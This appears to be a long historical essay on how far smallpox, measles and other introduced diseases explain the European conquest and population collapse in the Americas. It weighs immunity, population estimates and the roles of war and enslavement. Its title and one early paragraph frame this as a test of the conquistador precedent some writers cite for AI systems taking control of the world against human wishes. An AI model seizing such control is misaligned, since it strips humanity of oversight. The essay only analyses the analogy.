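# Epidemic disease in European conquest and what it means for AI takeover analogies

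## What the dispute is about and the terms it needs

Between 1492 and the end of the nineteenth century, European states and settlers took control of the Americas, Australia and most of the Pacific islands. The first invading forces were often very small. The Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec and Inca rulers in the 1520s and 1530s numbered in the hundreds, in countries of millions. Smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases new to these regions arrived with the Europeans, ahead of them, or some years later. The Indigenous population of the Americas then fell by as much as 95 percent within about a century, according to the historian and physician David S. Jones, who reviews the debate over the causes in *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003).

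Historians agree that disease killed on an enormous scale, but they disagree about why it killed so many and what the deaths explain. According to Alfred Crosby's thesis, influential since the 1970s, most of the collapse happened because the diseases were new to the people they infected. Other historians hold that war, enslavement and hunger made the diseases as deadly as they were. Another question is whether death on this scale allowed the Europeans to win or resulted from their victory.

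Some writers on AI risk cite the conquistadors, a small and capable force that took over a much larger society, as a precedent for AI takeover. In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control over the world's resources and decisions against human wishes. Critics answer that the conquest succeeded mainly because of disease. If they are right, the precedent is much weaker evidence of what capability alone can achieve.

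Participants in the dispute often conflate three outcomes that need separate explanations. Military conquest means a European power defeated or absorbed the existing government. Population collapse means the number of Indigenous people fell steeply, whoever ruled them. Replacement means settlers and their descendants became the majority on the land.

These outcomes often came decades apart, and sometimes one came without the others. The Spaniards and their allies took the Aztec capital in 1521, but *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) adopts an estimate in which the population of central Mexico kept falling until about 1650. Deaths in the Mexican epidemic of 1545 cannot have contributed to the victory of 1521. Jones reports that the Peruvian region of Huamanga, which also came under Spanish rule, lost only about 20 percent of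 its people between 1532 and 1570. On the coast of New England, the deaths came before conquest. John Smith found the shore well populated in 1614, and five years later another English captain found empty villages, before any lasting English colony existed there. Disease could therefore have been decisive in New England even if it mattered little in Huamanga.

### Smallpox, and how many it could kill

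Smallpox appears more often than any other disease in this history. The variola virus causes it, and humans are its only natural host. According to Singapore's National Centre for Infectious Diseases (NCID), it spreads through droplets from the nose and throat and through contaminated objects, and a patient is infectious for about three weeks, from the onset of fever until the last scab falls off.

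Smallpox usually incubates for 10 to 14 days, during which the person may feel well and cannot infect anyone. High fever, vomiting and prostration follow for about four days, and then a rash, whose scabs fall off around two weeks after it first appears (US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, *Clinical Signs and Symptoms of Smallpox*). An infected traveller could therefore walk for a week or more in good health and bring the disease to a town that no European had seen. But by the time he could infect others, he was usually too ill to go further. According to the Merck Manuals, a set of medical reference works, each case leads to 4 to 10 new ones, but the disease tends to spread slowly, mainly among close contacts. Long-distance spread needed a steady traffic of people between settlements.

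The case fatality rate is the share of infected people who die of the disease. The CDC puts the rate for smallpox at about 30 percent overall among unvaccinated people. NCID gives up to 30 to 50 percent for variola major, the severe strain, in susceptible populations, and 1 to 2 percent for variola minor, the mild one. The rate also depends on the patient's circumstances. Measles killed 40 percent of the soldiers who caught it during the siege of Paris in the Franco-Prussian War, Jones notes, even though they came from a population that had lived with the disease for centuries.

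Population mortality is the share of the whole population that dies in an epidemic. It equals the case fatality rate multiplied by the share of people who fall ill. If 85 percent of a town catches smallpox, the highest attack rate the Merck Manuals give for unvaccinated people, and 30 percent of the sick die, the town loses about a quarter of its people. At a case fatality rate of 50 percent, it loses a little over 40 percent. Both losses would be catastrophic but far below 90 percent.

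One ordinary smallpox epidemic therefore cannot account for a loss of 90 percent. Koch and colleagues count at least eight major diseases that reached the Americas, and estimate that if each killed 30 percent of the remaining population, about 95 percent would die in total. The multiplication is right (0.7 to the eighth power is about 0.06), but it leaves out births between epidemics, and 30 percent is high for some of the diseases. Jones cites population losses among South Pacific islanders of 3 to 25 percent from measles and 2.5 to 25 percent from influenza. If each of the eight diseases killed 10 percent, 43 percent of the population would survive them all. Hunger, overwork and a lack of people to nurse the sick could raise the death toll of every epidemic, and they also lower the birth rate. Jones points out that even a slight excess of deaths over births, enough to shrink a population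 by 2 or 3 percent a year, would by itself remove around 90 percent in a century, so a very large total loss does not prove that any single epidemic was very large.

### Two kinds of protection

All people, except those with rare genetic disorders, can mount an immune response to a new infection. Writers on the conquests often say that Indigenous people had "no immunity", which is therefore literally false. The phrase also conflates two different claims.

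Acquired immunity is protection gained from an earlier infection or from inoculation. Recovery from smallpox, for example, gives long-lasting protection. Acquired immunity is not inherited, though a mother passes some short-lived antibodies to her baby. Inherited resistance is a genetic difference that makes infection less likely or less severe. The standard example is the sickle cell trait, which protects against malaria.

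Europeans' advantage in acquired immunity came from childhood infection. Smallpox and measles were endemic in much of early modern Europe, meaning they circulated constantly, so most people caught them when young. Many viral infections are milder in children, and adults had usually had the disease already, so they could nurse sick children. Smallpox still killed many children, but those who grew up were mostly immune. Where these diseases came only at long intervals, adults and children fell ill together, and few people were well enough to fetch water or bring in the harvest.

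Iceland shows how much vulnerability to smallpox depended on exposure. Its population was too small to keep the disease in circulation. When smallpox returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed about 18,000 of roughly 50,000 people, or 36 percent, by the figures Jones uses; Koch and colleagues put the toll at 20 to 25 percent. European ancestry did not spare the Icelanders. In *The Epidemiology of Smallpox*, a chapter of the standard history of the disease's eradication, Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988) list Iceland, Hawaii, Tahiti, Mauritius and the Caribbean islands as places where smallpox caused disastrous epidemics and then died out. Each time it died out, a new generation grew up without immunity.

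A virgin-soil epidemic occurs in a population with no previous contact with the disease, so almost nobody has acquired immunity. Iceland's smallpox epidemic of 1707 falls just outside this definition because the disease had been there before, but anyone born since the last outbreak was in much the same position.

The evidence for a difference in inherited resistance is much weaker. Jones reports that scientists have documented no racial susceptibility to smallpox, and he doubts that smallpox and measles had been in Europe long enough by the sixteenth century for natural selection to have had much effect. One study in India found that children with type A blood were seven times as likely to catch smallpox as other children. If that finding holds generally, Indigenous Americans would have had some protection, because nearly all of them are type O. The immunologist Francis Black found that isolated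 Amazonian peoples responded normally to measles and to several vaccines. He suggested that they were vulnerable instead because of their limited genetic variety, since measles virus that has adapted to one person's immune system may do more harm in the next person if the two are genetically alike. This is plausible, but Jones treats it as speculation. He thinks the question of inherited resistance will never be settled, because populations had mixed for five centuries before anyone could study it properly.

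The difference affects how long an advantage could last. A gap in acquired immunity closes among the survivors of the first epidemic, at least for that disease, and for their descendants if the disease becomes endemic. A gap in inherited resistance would last for many generations. Survivors don't acquire lasting immunity to every disease, since influenza changes enough to infect people again and most bacterial infections leave little protection.

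### "Unplanned" and "decisive"

A force multiplier is a factor that lets a force achieve more than it could with its numbers and weapons alone. Disease acts as one when there is a disease asymmetry, meaning that an epidemic harms one side of a conflict much more than the other.

To call such a multiplier unplanned is to claim both that the conqueror did not intend it and that he could not direct it. The smallpox that reached Mexico in 1520 was unplanned in both respects, since the Spaniards did not intend it and could not choose where it spread or when it stopped. A colonist who gave infected cloth to an enemy would intend the epidemic but still be unable to direct it. Forced labour is harder to classify. A mine owner usually wanted his workers alive, but he decided how much they ate and how long they worked, so he had some control over how many of them an epidemic killed. If hunger and overwork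 account for much of the mortality, then "unplanned" describes the arrival of the disease better than it describes the death toll.

Disease was "decisive" for an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. Anyone who calls disease decisive has to specify a date as well as an outcome, because an epidemic may have determined that a city fell in a particular year without determining whether it would ever fall. A defender of Crosby and a critic can both be right if one means the year and the other means the century.

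More than one factor can be decisive in this sense. If an invasion needs both local allies and an epidemic to succeed, removing either one changes the result, so showing that the allies were indispensable does not show that the epidemic was dispensable. The share of deaths caused by disease does not show whether disease was decisive either. Disease could cause most of the deaths in a war whose result was never in doubt, or it could change the result by killing only a few people, such as a ruler, at the right moment.

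Jones suggests imagining that smallpox had struck the Aztec capital after Cortés's first retreat instead of during the later siege, or that Eurasian diseases had reached the Americas in the 1420s and given people there two generations to recover. Both alternatives keep the epidemics but change when they happened, so they test whether the timing was decisive. This is a narrower question than whether the conquests needed disease at all.

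### How many people lived in the Americas in 1492

Nobody counted the people living in the Americas in 1492. Mexico's first comprehensive census dates from 1568, almost fifty years after the Spaniards arrived, and other regions had none until later. Every population estimate for 1492 therefore relies on later or indirect evidence and on an assumption about how many people had already died.

In the 1930s the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber compiled estimates of each people's population at first contact with Europeans and reached a total of 8.4 million for the hemisphere. Ángel Rosenblat, who also took early colonial counts largely at face value, arrived at about 13 million in 1954. Henry Dobyns objected in the 1960s that epidemics had struck many peoples before any European recorded their numbers. He put the decline at more than 95 percent and proposed a total of up to 112 million. Most later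 estimates fall between these extremes. The geographer William Denevan proposed 54 million in 1992. Koch and colleagues combined 119 published regional estimates and arrived at 60.5 million, with the middle half of their results between 44.8 and 78.2 million.

Koch and colleagues also worked out what each starting figure implies if about 6 million Indigenous people were alive in 1600:

| Estimate | People in 1492 (millions) | Loss by 1600 |
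|---|---|---|
| Kroeber | 8.4 | 29% |
| Rosenblat | about 13 | 55% |
| Denevan | 54 | 89% |
| Koch and colleagues | 60.5 | 90% |
| Dobyns | up to 112 | 94% |

The last column depends entirely on the one before it. If Kroeber's figure is right, the Americas lost roughly the same share of their population over a century as Iceland lost in one smallpox epidemic, which leaves little to explain. Dobyns's figure implies that about a hundred million people disappeared, most of them without being seen by anyone who could record it. The starting population also determines how badly the first conquerors were outnumbered.

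Dobyns's total is also weak evidence because it takes the death rate as an input. A total calculated from the number of survivors by assuming that 95 percent died cannot be used to show that 95 percent died. Koch and colleagues avoid relying on any one method, but they included all the earlier studies without judging their quality, so their midpoint summarizes scholarly opinion and depends on whatever those studies assumed. Their range for the loss, 87 to 92 percent, is also too narrow, because they varied the starting population but held the figure for 1600 at 6 million. Published estimates for the years between 1600 and 1700 range from 4.5 to 14.4 million. With the highest of those and a starting population of 60.5 million, the loss is 76 percent.

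The later part of the decline is more certain. Central Mexico's population fell from about 2.7 million at the time of the 1568 census to a low of about 1.5 million around 1650. This drop of more than 40 percent happened under established Spanish rule, and its size does not depend on which population estimate one accepts for 1492.

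## The case that introduced disease was decisive

Historians long credited the victories of Cortés in Mexico and Pizarro in Peru to Spanish weapons, strategy and leadership, but from the 1970s many credited disease instead. In this newer account, which Jones reviews, the Aztecs and Incas would have been formidable opponents if smallpox had not devastated them first. The historian Karen Kupperman went further, arguing that disease, rather than better technology, defeated Indigenous peoples in the early years of colonization.

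Jones criticises much of this literature but shares its starting point: he thinks infectious disease must have had a dominant role in the deaths, because so many accounts, from Quebec to Peru, describe appalling epidemics. Some epidemics spread along trade routes or arrived with a few missionaries, and reached communities that seemed intact. These cases support the argument best, because war and forced labour cannot explain deaths in a community that colonists had not yet attacked or put to work.

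### Four versions of the argument

The historian William McNeill made the broadest claim, in *Plagues and Peoples* (1976), a world history organized around infectious disease. He came to the subject through the role of smallpox in the fall of the Aztec empire. He argued that constant infection gives large, long-connected societies some protection, so when they meet an isolated society, the isolated one loses far more people. According to Jones, McNeill valued this explanation because epidemics are "independent of human intention", which was also why earlier historians had neglected them.

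Crosby published his definition of virgin-soil epidemics in the same year and called their victims "immunologically almost defenseless". But he ended the article by playing down genetic weakness. He stressed the lack of childhood exposure, malnutrition and the social chaos of colonization, and reported that scientists leaned towards environmental explanations for Native Americans' susceptibility. In later work he described an Old World "superman" with inherited as well as acquired defences. Historians can therefore cite Crosby both for and against genetic weakness. He consistently held that the exchange of diseases between the Old World and its colonies was unequal, and the Texas Observer (2002) quotes him calling it "wondrously one-sided".

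Dobyns estimated that 18 million people lived in North America before contact, twenty times Kroeber's estimate. He worked backwards from the number of survivors, using death rates from well-documented recent epidemics. If he was right, epidemics had often spread ahead of the colonists. Jones reports that archaeologists have since narrowed the range to between 2 and 12 million, so Dobyns's figure now looks too high even to many who accept his objection to Kroeber.

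The geographer Jared Diamond set disease within a longer causal chain in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). Eurasia's main axis runs east to west, so crops and livestock could spread across it while staying in similar climates. Farming then supported dense populations, armies and states, while livestock passed on microbes that became human epidemic diseases. Diamond argued that over the centuries Eurasians "evolved substantial resistance" to these diseases. When they met people without previous exposure, the resulting epidemics killed up to 99 percent of those people. Diamond offered this account as an alternative to racial explanations of history, but Jones objects that it still depends on a biological difference between peoples, since by 1532 Pizarro's men and Atahualpa's would have had genetically different immune systems.

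Crosby's 1976 article and Diamond's book therefore lead to different predictions about Europeans who had grown up without smallpox. These Europeans should have died at similar rates if the missing protection was acquired immunity, but at much lower rates if it was inherited resistance.

### How many people fall ill when nobody is immune

The final-size equation, a standard formula in epidemiology, gives a rough idea of what acquired immunity can do. Let R be the number of people each patient would infect if nobody were immune, and let z be the share of the population that has caught the disease by the end of the epidemic. If people mix at random, each person has on average Rz potentially infectious contacts during the epidemic. The chance of escaping infection from all of them is exp(−Rz). The people who escape make up 1 − z of the population, so:

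z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

With R = 5, towards the lower end of the range for smallpox, about 99 percent of the population falls ill. With a case fatality rate of 30 percent, about 30 percent of the population dies.

If half the people had smallpox as children, each patient infects only 2.5 others at the start. The share z of the susceptible half who fall ill solves z = 1 − exp(−2.5z), which gives 89 percent, or about 45 percent of the whole population. If 30 percent of those who fall ill die, the population falls by 13 percent.

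| Immune at the start | Fall ill | Die, at 30% case fatality |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 30% |
| 50% | 45% | 13% |
| 75% | 9% | 3% |
| 80% or more | no large epidemic | close to 0% |

These numbers are illustrative. People do not mix at random, some flee, and nobody knows R for a sixteenth-century town.

In a war, the gap between the two sides can be larger than the gap between rows of this table. If 90 percent of the invaders had smallpox in childhood and they camp among defenders who have no immunity, about 10 percent of the invaders fall ill and 3 percent die, compared with 99 percent and 30 percent of the defenders. An invader without immunity runs the same risk as a defender, but only one invader in ten lacks immunity.

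The defenders also fall ill at nearly the same time. If each person infects five others, one case leads to 5 new cases, then 25, 125 and 625, so most cases in a town of a few thousand come in one or two rounds of infection, within a few weeks. During those weeks the town has hardly any healthy adults, while its enemy is close to full strength. This could decide a siege even if most of the sick eventually recovered.

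However, the calculation also sets a limit on Crosby's mechanism. Even if everyone falls ill, population mortality cannot exceed the case fatality rate, so a single epidemic can kill half or more of a population only if the disease kills more of its patients than usual.

### Why more of the sick might die

Defenders of the disease argument explain a higher case fatality rate in several ways, most of which follow from everyone falling ill at the same time. One explanation is the lack of healthy people to nurse the sick. Another is that many viral infections are more severe in adults, who also grew the food and held the important offices.

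The damage could outlast the epidemic. The historian William Cronon, whom Jones quotes, describes New England villages that were too sick to plant corn or hunt in autumn and were weak from hunger when the next infection arrived. Some infections also arrived together. Measles suppresses part of the immune system and leaves survivors more vulnerable to other diseases, especially tuberculosis. In the influenza pandemic of 1918, patients who had viral and bacterial pneumonia at once died at higher rates than either infection alone would explain. Jones thinks a similar effect in the Americas is plausible, though nobody has been able to estimate its size.

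An epidemic could also remove a society's leaders. Smallpox killed Aztec leaders while the Spaniards were immune, according to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* (2024), a medical review. In Fiji in 1875, measles reached the leaders first because they met at a series of conferences about a treaty with Britain and carried the virus from the royal family to regional chiefs and then to local ones.

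The disadvantage lasted beyond the first epidemic. Alexander von Humboldt, in *Upon the Physical Causes Which Arrest the Progress of Mexican Population* (1811), observed that smallpox became epidemic in Mexico only every 17 or 18 years, although ships from Europe often brought it in. He thought the long intervals made it more dangerous for adults, since many of them had never had it. In 1779, more than 250 years after the disease first arrived, it killed over 9,000 people in Mexico City alone.

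### Iceland, the Yanomami and the Hitnü

Iceland's smallpox epidemic of 1707 is nearly a direct test of the two predictions, because the victims were Europeans. *Vaccination*, a nineteenth-century medical report, traces the outbreak to the clothes of an Icelandic student who had left Copenhagen to escape smallpox, caught it on the ship and died. The report supports the higher estimate of the death toll, about 36 percent of the population, and records thirty to forty burials in a single day in some thinly populated parishes. *Collectanea Medica*, an early nineteenth-century medical miscellany, puts the toll at about 16,000, more than a quarter of the population.

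By either figure, a European population suffered losses on a scale that writers on the Americas often attribute to Indigenous biology. If 36 percent of Icelanders died, smallpox killed at least 36 percent of those who caught it, so its case fatality rate was above the usual 30 percent even in Iceland. The lower figure is consistent with that usual rate if nearly everyone fell ill.

In 1968 the geneticist James Neel studied the first measles outbreak among isolated Yanomami communities in Venezuela and Brazil. According to Slate (2000), he had learned shortly before leaving that measles was already spreading two days' travel from his site, and had obtained vaccine to create "fire breaks", but he could not carry out the plan as intended. Many Yanomami died, but Neel found no evidence of an innate susceptibility to measles, so a high death toll in a virgin-soil epidemic is not by itself a sign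 of genetic weakness.

The Hitnü, hunter-gatherers in the Arauca region of Colombia, had a similar epidemic in 1964. *Epidemia (romé) de sarampión entre los Hitnü (Arauca, Colombia, 1964)* (Amaya-Castellanos, Lobo-Guerrero and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from field notes taken among survivors between 1976 and 1982 and interviews with older Hitnü in 2023 and 2024. Around 1962, about 300 people had left scattered forest settlements to live in one village beside a rancher's house. Measles arrived two years later and killed at least 100 of them. Survivors recalled that everyone fell ill, that hardly any old people were left, and that they burned the village and went back to the forest. A count in 1981 still showed few people over 20.

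There are no death records, so the toll is based on the memories of relatives, settlers and doctors. If the toll is roughly right, measles killed a third of the village without any siege or forced labour. This supports Crosby's mechanism, but the Hitnü were not living as they had before contact. They had just given up a semi-nomadic life and crowded into one place at a settler's invitation, and settlers had hunted and killed people in the region during the previous decade. It is therefore impossible to separate the effect of a new disease from the effect of a new way of living in this case.

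*The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) cites a smallpox death rate of 70 percent among the Haida of Alaska, about twice the highest estimate for Iceland. Inherited vulnerability is one possible explanation for the difference.

### Did Europeans inherit resistance?

Diamond's version is right only if natural selection made Europeans more resistant to the diseases they carried, Indigenous Americans lacked the same protection, and the difference was large enough to affect how many died. The first of these claims has the best evidence.

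A 2026 preprint by Maravall-López, Truong and colleagues, *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system*, compared the gene variants that selection made more common in West Eurasia over the last 10,000 years with the variants linked to disease today. The favoured variants tend to go with a lower risk of tuberculosis, influenza, pneumonia and intestinal infections, so Diamond was right that selection pushed in this direction. But the overall correlation between selection and infection risk is weak, about −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it does not measure how many more infected Europeans survived because of these variants. No one can run such a study on living smallpox patients, because vaccination eradicated the disease in the 1970s.

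Jones's objection about timing has weakened somewhat since 2003. He dated the arrival of smallpox and measles in Europe to the second or third century CE, while Collen and colleagues put the first infections of Europeans in the sixth century BCE. Selection would then have had about 2,000 years to act before Columbus, instead of roughly 1,300. Still, 2,000 years may not be enough. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026) tracks the variant CCR5-Δ32, which makes people with two copies completely resistant to the main type of HIV. Selection raised its frequency from about 2 percent to 8 percent between roughly 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, for reasons that remain uncertain. A variant protecting against smallpox that spread at the same pace would still have been absent from most Europeans in 1492. Smallpox might have selected more strongly, but nobody has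 identified the genes involved.

A further complication is that Europeans may have spent centuries adapting to a smallpox virus that differed from the one that reached Mexico. All known modern strains share an ancestor from the sixteenth or seventeenth century, according to *Smallpox in Greece* (2025), a medical review. Strains from European burials of 600 to 1000 CE carried a different set of genes, and researchers do not know how deadly they were. *Ancient DNA insights into pathogens and their hosts* (Blevins, Ávila-Arcos and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody has recovered a smallpox genome from any epidemic in the Americas.

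Even the Black Death has not left a clear genetic trace. Blevins and colleagues describe a study of 516 people from medieval London and Denmark that appeared to show changes in survivors' immune genes after the plague. When another team corrected for uneven data in 2025, the main result disappeared. *Urbanization and genetic homogenization in the medieval Low Countries* (2025) also found no major change in most immune genes among people buried in one city over ten centuries, though it could not rule out selection on individual genes. By contrast, *Temporal shifts in polygenic traits track major epidemics in Western Eurasia* (2026) links changes in inherited infection risk to the Antonine plague of the second century and the Justinianic plague of the sixth. The question is open, but we can no longer reasonably assume that a great epidemic must have left the survivors' descendants much more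 resistant.

Collen and colleagues point out that smallpox went on killing about 30 percent of the Europeans who caught it until vaccination. This is the strongest evidence against a large inherited European advantage. Indigenous patients might have died at a higher rate under the same conditions, but sixteenth-century records do not allow that comparison.

Direct evidence from Indigenous Americans gives Diamond little support either. Black found normal vaccine responses in isolated Amazonian peoples, which rules out a general failure of their immune systems to recognize the viruses, though it does not prove that they would have survived the diseases. Tuberculosis is the main exception. Yanomami patients had unusually weak cellular immunity to it, which may be inherited or a side effect of the parasites many of them carry. Selection for resistance to tuberculosis in Europeans is also comparatively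 well documented. However, tuberculosis usually kills slowly, and the Americas already had a form of it that came from seals, so it cannot explain the sudden epidemics of the conquest period.

Researchers have also looked for signs that the epidemics changed the survivors' genes. *Genetic insights into the peoples who shaped the American continent* (Tavares, Missaggia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the Northwest Coast of North America, variants of the immune gene HLA-DQA1 that almost everyone carried before contact became much rarer afterwards. This would be expected if people with those variants were more likely to die, but a population crash and mixing with newcomers can also change gene frequencies. Collen and colleagues consider it very hard to separate selection from chance over so short a period. *Genome-Wide Selection Scans in Mexican Indigenous Populations* (Miron-Toruno, Morett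 and colleagues, 2025) found possible selection on several immune genes in 76 people from 27 Mexican groups. The sample is small, and some of that selection may be much older than the conquest.

Black's own hypothesis, that measles did more harm because its victims were genetically alike, avoids most of these objections because it requires no evolved European resistance. The relevant genes, called HLA genes, code for molecules that display fragments of a virus to the immune system. *Ancient genomics study reveals low HLA diversity in eastern hunter-gatherers* (2026) confirms that these genes vary little in several populations with a small effective population size, including Indigenous Americans. (Effective population size is a genetic measure of how many people contributed to later generations, and is usually far below the head count.) Black's premise is therefore sound, but no one has tested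 whether the similarity made measles or smallpox deadlier in the Americas, and Neel's Yanomami study gives no sign that it did.

The argument that disease was decisive does not depend on Diamond's genetic claim. A lack of acquired immunity can by itself make most of a town fall ill within weeks while an invading army stays healthy, and Iceland shows that it could help kill a quarter to a third of a population of European descent. The lack of acquired immunity does not explain why the Haida died at about twice that rate.

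## The case that war, enslavement and hunger made disease so deadly

Many historians attribute death rates well above Iceland's to the way Europeans treated the people they colonized. This explanation is older than the disease thesis. In the sixteenth century, the Spanish friar Bartolomé de Las Casas blamed the population collapse on his countrymen's killing and torture. Most historians who make the argument today accept that disease killed a great many people, but they argue that war, enslavement and hunger largely determined how many.

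Jones thinks the contribution of genes and lack of prior exposure is probably unknowable, but that the evidence for social conditions is strong. Although the epidemics were unusually severe, he thinks they may have had the same causes as epidemics elsewhere, such as poverty and malnutrition. *Beyond Germs* (2015), a collection of ten essays edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, goes further. In her review, *Devastation beyond germs* (2017), the medical geographer Jody Decker summarizes the book's central argument as being that disease contributed to depopulation but was not necessarily the dominant factor. Kelton argues in his chapter that colonial violence and war did more than smallpox to reduce the Cherokee population.

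Andrés Reséndez, in *The Other Slavery* (2016), treats enslavement as central. Historians estimate that Europeans and their descendants enslaved two to five million Indigenous people in the Americas from the fifteenth to the nineteenth century. Reséndez argues that historians have overlooked this slavery partly because it continued under other names, such as debt labour, after Spain banned it. Jeffrey Ostler, in *Disease Has Never Been Just Disease for Native Americans* (2020), argues that diseases crippled Native communities less because people lacked immunity than because colonialism had made them vulnerable.

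Some of these historians claim that hunger and war raised the death toll of epidemics, while others make the stronger claim that hunger and war mattered more than immunity did. The evidence for the weaker claim is much better.

### How colonization could make an epidemic deadlier

Malnutrition is the clearest way that conquest made disease deadlier. Some vitamin deficiencies break down the skin, the body's first barrier against infection, and protein deficiency weakens both antibodies and immune cells. Vitamin A deficiency makes measles more likely to kill. Infection then worsens malnutrition, because a sick person needs more calories and protein but has less appetite. Colonists caused much of this malnutrition. Jones notes that Spanish sheep ruined farmland in Mexico and English livestock overran crops in New England. But he also reports that many peoples were badly nourished before any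 European arrived, and that life expectancy in Mesoamerican cities was only 21 to 26 years.

War and flight had a similar effect, since people who leave their fields at planting time have nothing to harvest. In the winter of 1863–64 the US Army destroyed the cornfields and peach trees of the Navajo to drive them from their land, then marched 8,000 to 9,000 of them 250 miles to a barren reservation at Bosque Redondo in New Mexico. Ostler reports that several hundred died on the way and as many as 2,500 died of disease and starvation over the next four years. That is close to 30 percent, about the share that an ordinary smallpox epidemic kills in a town where nobody is immune. Afterwards the government let the survivors go home, and their numbers grew.

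Forced resettlement crowded people together, often without clean water. In 1838 the army held about 16,000 Cherokee in camps for several months before expelling them to what is now Oklahoma. By Ostler's figures, about 2,000 died in the camps of dysentery, whooping cough, measles and fevers, 1,500 more died on the journey, and 500 soon after they arrived, in total a quarter of those held. The Cherokee had dealt with Europeans for generations by then, and dysentery leaves little lasting immunity in anyone, so a lack of previous contact explains little of this toll.

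Crowding also makes an epidemic larger, and under the final-size equation the effect is largest where many people are already immune. Where nobody is immune, nearly everyone falls ill even without crowding. If three-quarters of the people are immune, and crowding doubles the number each patient would infect in a fully susceptible population from five to ten, the share of people who fall ill rises from 9 to 22 percent.

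War and slaving also spread smallpox over long distances faster than it would otherwise have travelled, because armies and slave traders kept people moving whether they were well or not. Smallpox reached the Ohio Valley and the Great Lakes only in 1756–57, at least a century after Europeans did. Ostler explains that Native men who had gone east to fight for the French against the British caught it there and brought it home. He says the English trade in Native captives spread smallpox in a similar way in the Southeast, where it arrived in 1696.

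Finally, colonization lowered the number of births. Hunger and exhaustion reduce fertility, and slavers took women away from their husbands. Reséndez stresses that most Indigenous slaves were women and children, unlike the mostly male captives of the Atlantic trade. Raids therefore reduced future births by more than the number of people taken suggests.

The Sauk and Mesquakie, two allied peoples of Illinois, show how several of these causes could combine. The United States moved them four times. Their population fell from 6,000 in 1832 to 900 in 1869, a drop of 85 percent, or 5 percent a year. Ostler attributes this to constant disease, including smallpox in 1851, and to low fertility and infant deaths, which kept the survivors from replacing their losses. His figures may overstate the deaths, because the 1869 count may omit a group of Mesquakie who had returned to Iowa in the 1850s.

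### Why recovery matters

Whether a population grows between epidemics matters as much as how many people each epidemic kills. Suppose an epidemic kills 30 percent of a population every 20 years, and the population grows at a steady rate g during the 20 years before each one. Each cycle then multiplies the population by:

0.7 × (1 + g)^20

| Growth between epidemics, per year | Population left after a century (five epidemics) | Epidemics needed for a 90% fall |
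|---|---|---|
| −1% | 6% | 5 |
| 0% | 17% | 7 |
| 0.5% | 28% | 9 |
| 1% | 45% | 15 |
| 2% | 122% | never happens |

The population holds steady if it grows by about 1.8 percent a year between epidemics. At 2 percent, it slightly more than recovers before the next epidemic. At 1 percent, it falls by 90 percent after 15 epidemics, or 300 years, and at −1 percent it falls that far after five epidemics, or 100 years. Each epidemic kills the same share of people in every row of the table.

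The slow annual decline that Jones describes would produce the same loss in a century without any epidemics. It would be enough for births to equal 3 percent of the population each year and deaths 5.3 percent, a decline of 2.3 percent. An observer might see more burials than baptisms in a village each year but never a catastrophic year.

This arithmetic is the strongest argument for taking enslavement and hunger seriously, because they could turn growth into decline without making any epidemic worse. But it does not show that they did. Nobody recorded birth rates for most of these populations, and epidemics also reduce births by killing spouses and young adults. Premodern populations seldom grew by as much as 1 percent a year for long. At 0.5 percent annual growth, five such epidemics would remove 72 percent of a population even without enslavement.

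Losing 30 percent of the population in every epidemic is a pessimistic assumption for a single disease, since survivors of smallpox, for example, are immune when it returns. The assumption is more realistic for a series of different diseases that are all new to the population.

### Europe after the Black Death

The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years in the mid-fourteenth century, and Europe recovered. Christopher Browning (2022), in *Yehuda Bauer, the Concepts of Holocaust and Genocide, and the Issue of Settler Colonialism*, argues that conquest kept the Indigenous population of the Americas from doing the same. No foreign conqueror followed the plague into Europe, where many survivors ate better and had more freedom than before. In the Americas, the people who brought the diseases used the resulting weakness to destroy institutions, seize wealth, and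 enslave and massacre the survivors. Those who remained could not rebuild their numbers.

The two regions did respond very differently to a shortage of workers. In much of western Europe it improved the position of the surviving peasants, whereas a colonial ruler could respond with more coercion. Villafañe (2025), in *Epidemiological and Socioeconomic Disparities in the 1742–1743 Epidemic*, reviews earlier research on an unidentified disease that spread along the road between Buenos Aires and Lima. He finds that labour shortages after the epidemic led colonists to rely more on forced Indigenous and African labour, and that Indigenous communities that managed land in common and shared out food and work recovered faster than the colonial cities. These findings fit Browning's argument, but they are weak support because the study is inconsistent about which groups died at the highest rates.

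The comparison also has a serious flaw, because Europe did not suffer the same series of epidemics. The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019) contrasts population losses of about 30 percent in the Black Death with about 90 percent in the Americas, and partly attributes the difference to several waves of new diseases in the Americas. Plague returned to Europe many times, but later outbreaks rarely killed as many people across the continent.

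Europe's recovery was also slower than Browning implies. Much of the continent took between 80 and 150 years to regain its earlier population, an average growth rate of only 0.3 to 0.5 percent a year. A population growing at that rate would have shrunk steadily if a third of its people had died every generation. The Black Death therefore shows that a free population can recover from one enormous epidemic, but not how it would have fared after five or eight.

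### Neighbours who lost very different numbers

A better test is to compare peoples who had similar ancestry and met the same diseases under different conditions. If biology determined the losses, these peoples should have suffered similar ones. Jones collects several cases where they did not. The Maya of Lamanai, whom the Spaniards colonized heavily, died at a higher rate than the more isolated Maya of Tipu. Huamanga, which had a high birth rate, shrewd politics and good luck, lost only 20 percent of its people while much of Peru suffered severely. The Navajo fared better than the neighbouring Hopi because herding adapted more easily than farming to the demands of American settlement.

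The geographer Linda Newson compared populations across Spanish America before and after the collapse. On the coast of Peru the ratio was as high as 58 to 1, a loss of 98 percent. In the Peruvian highlands it was 3.4 to 1, a loss of 71 percent. Nicaragua's population shrank to a fortieth, and that of Chiapas, in southern Mexico, to about a fifth. Jones thinks differences this large among fairly similar peoples most likely reflect social conditions.

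That inference is too quick, because Spanish rule brought coercion and infection to the same places. A comparison between heavily and lightly colonized towns therefore cannot easily separate their effects. Tipu's isolation may have spared its people forced labour and hunger, or it may have kept infected visitors away. Losses in both Peru and Mexico also varied with elevation, and malaria and many intestinal infections spread more easily in hot lowlands. Huamanga fared better partly because its remote, high country protected it against disease.

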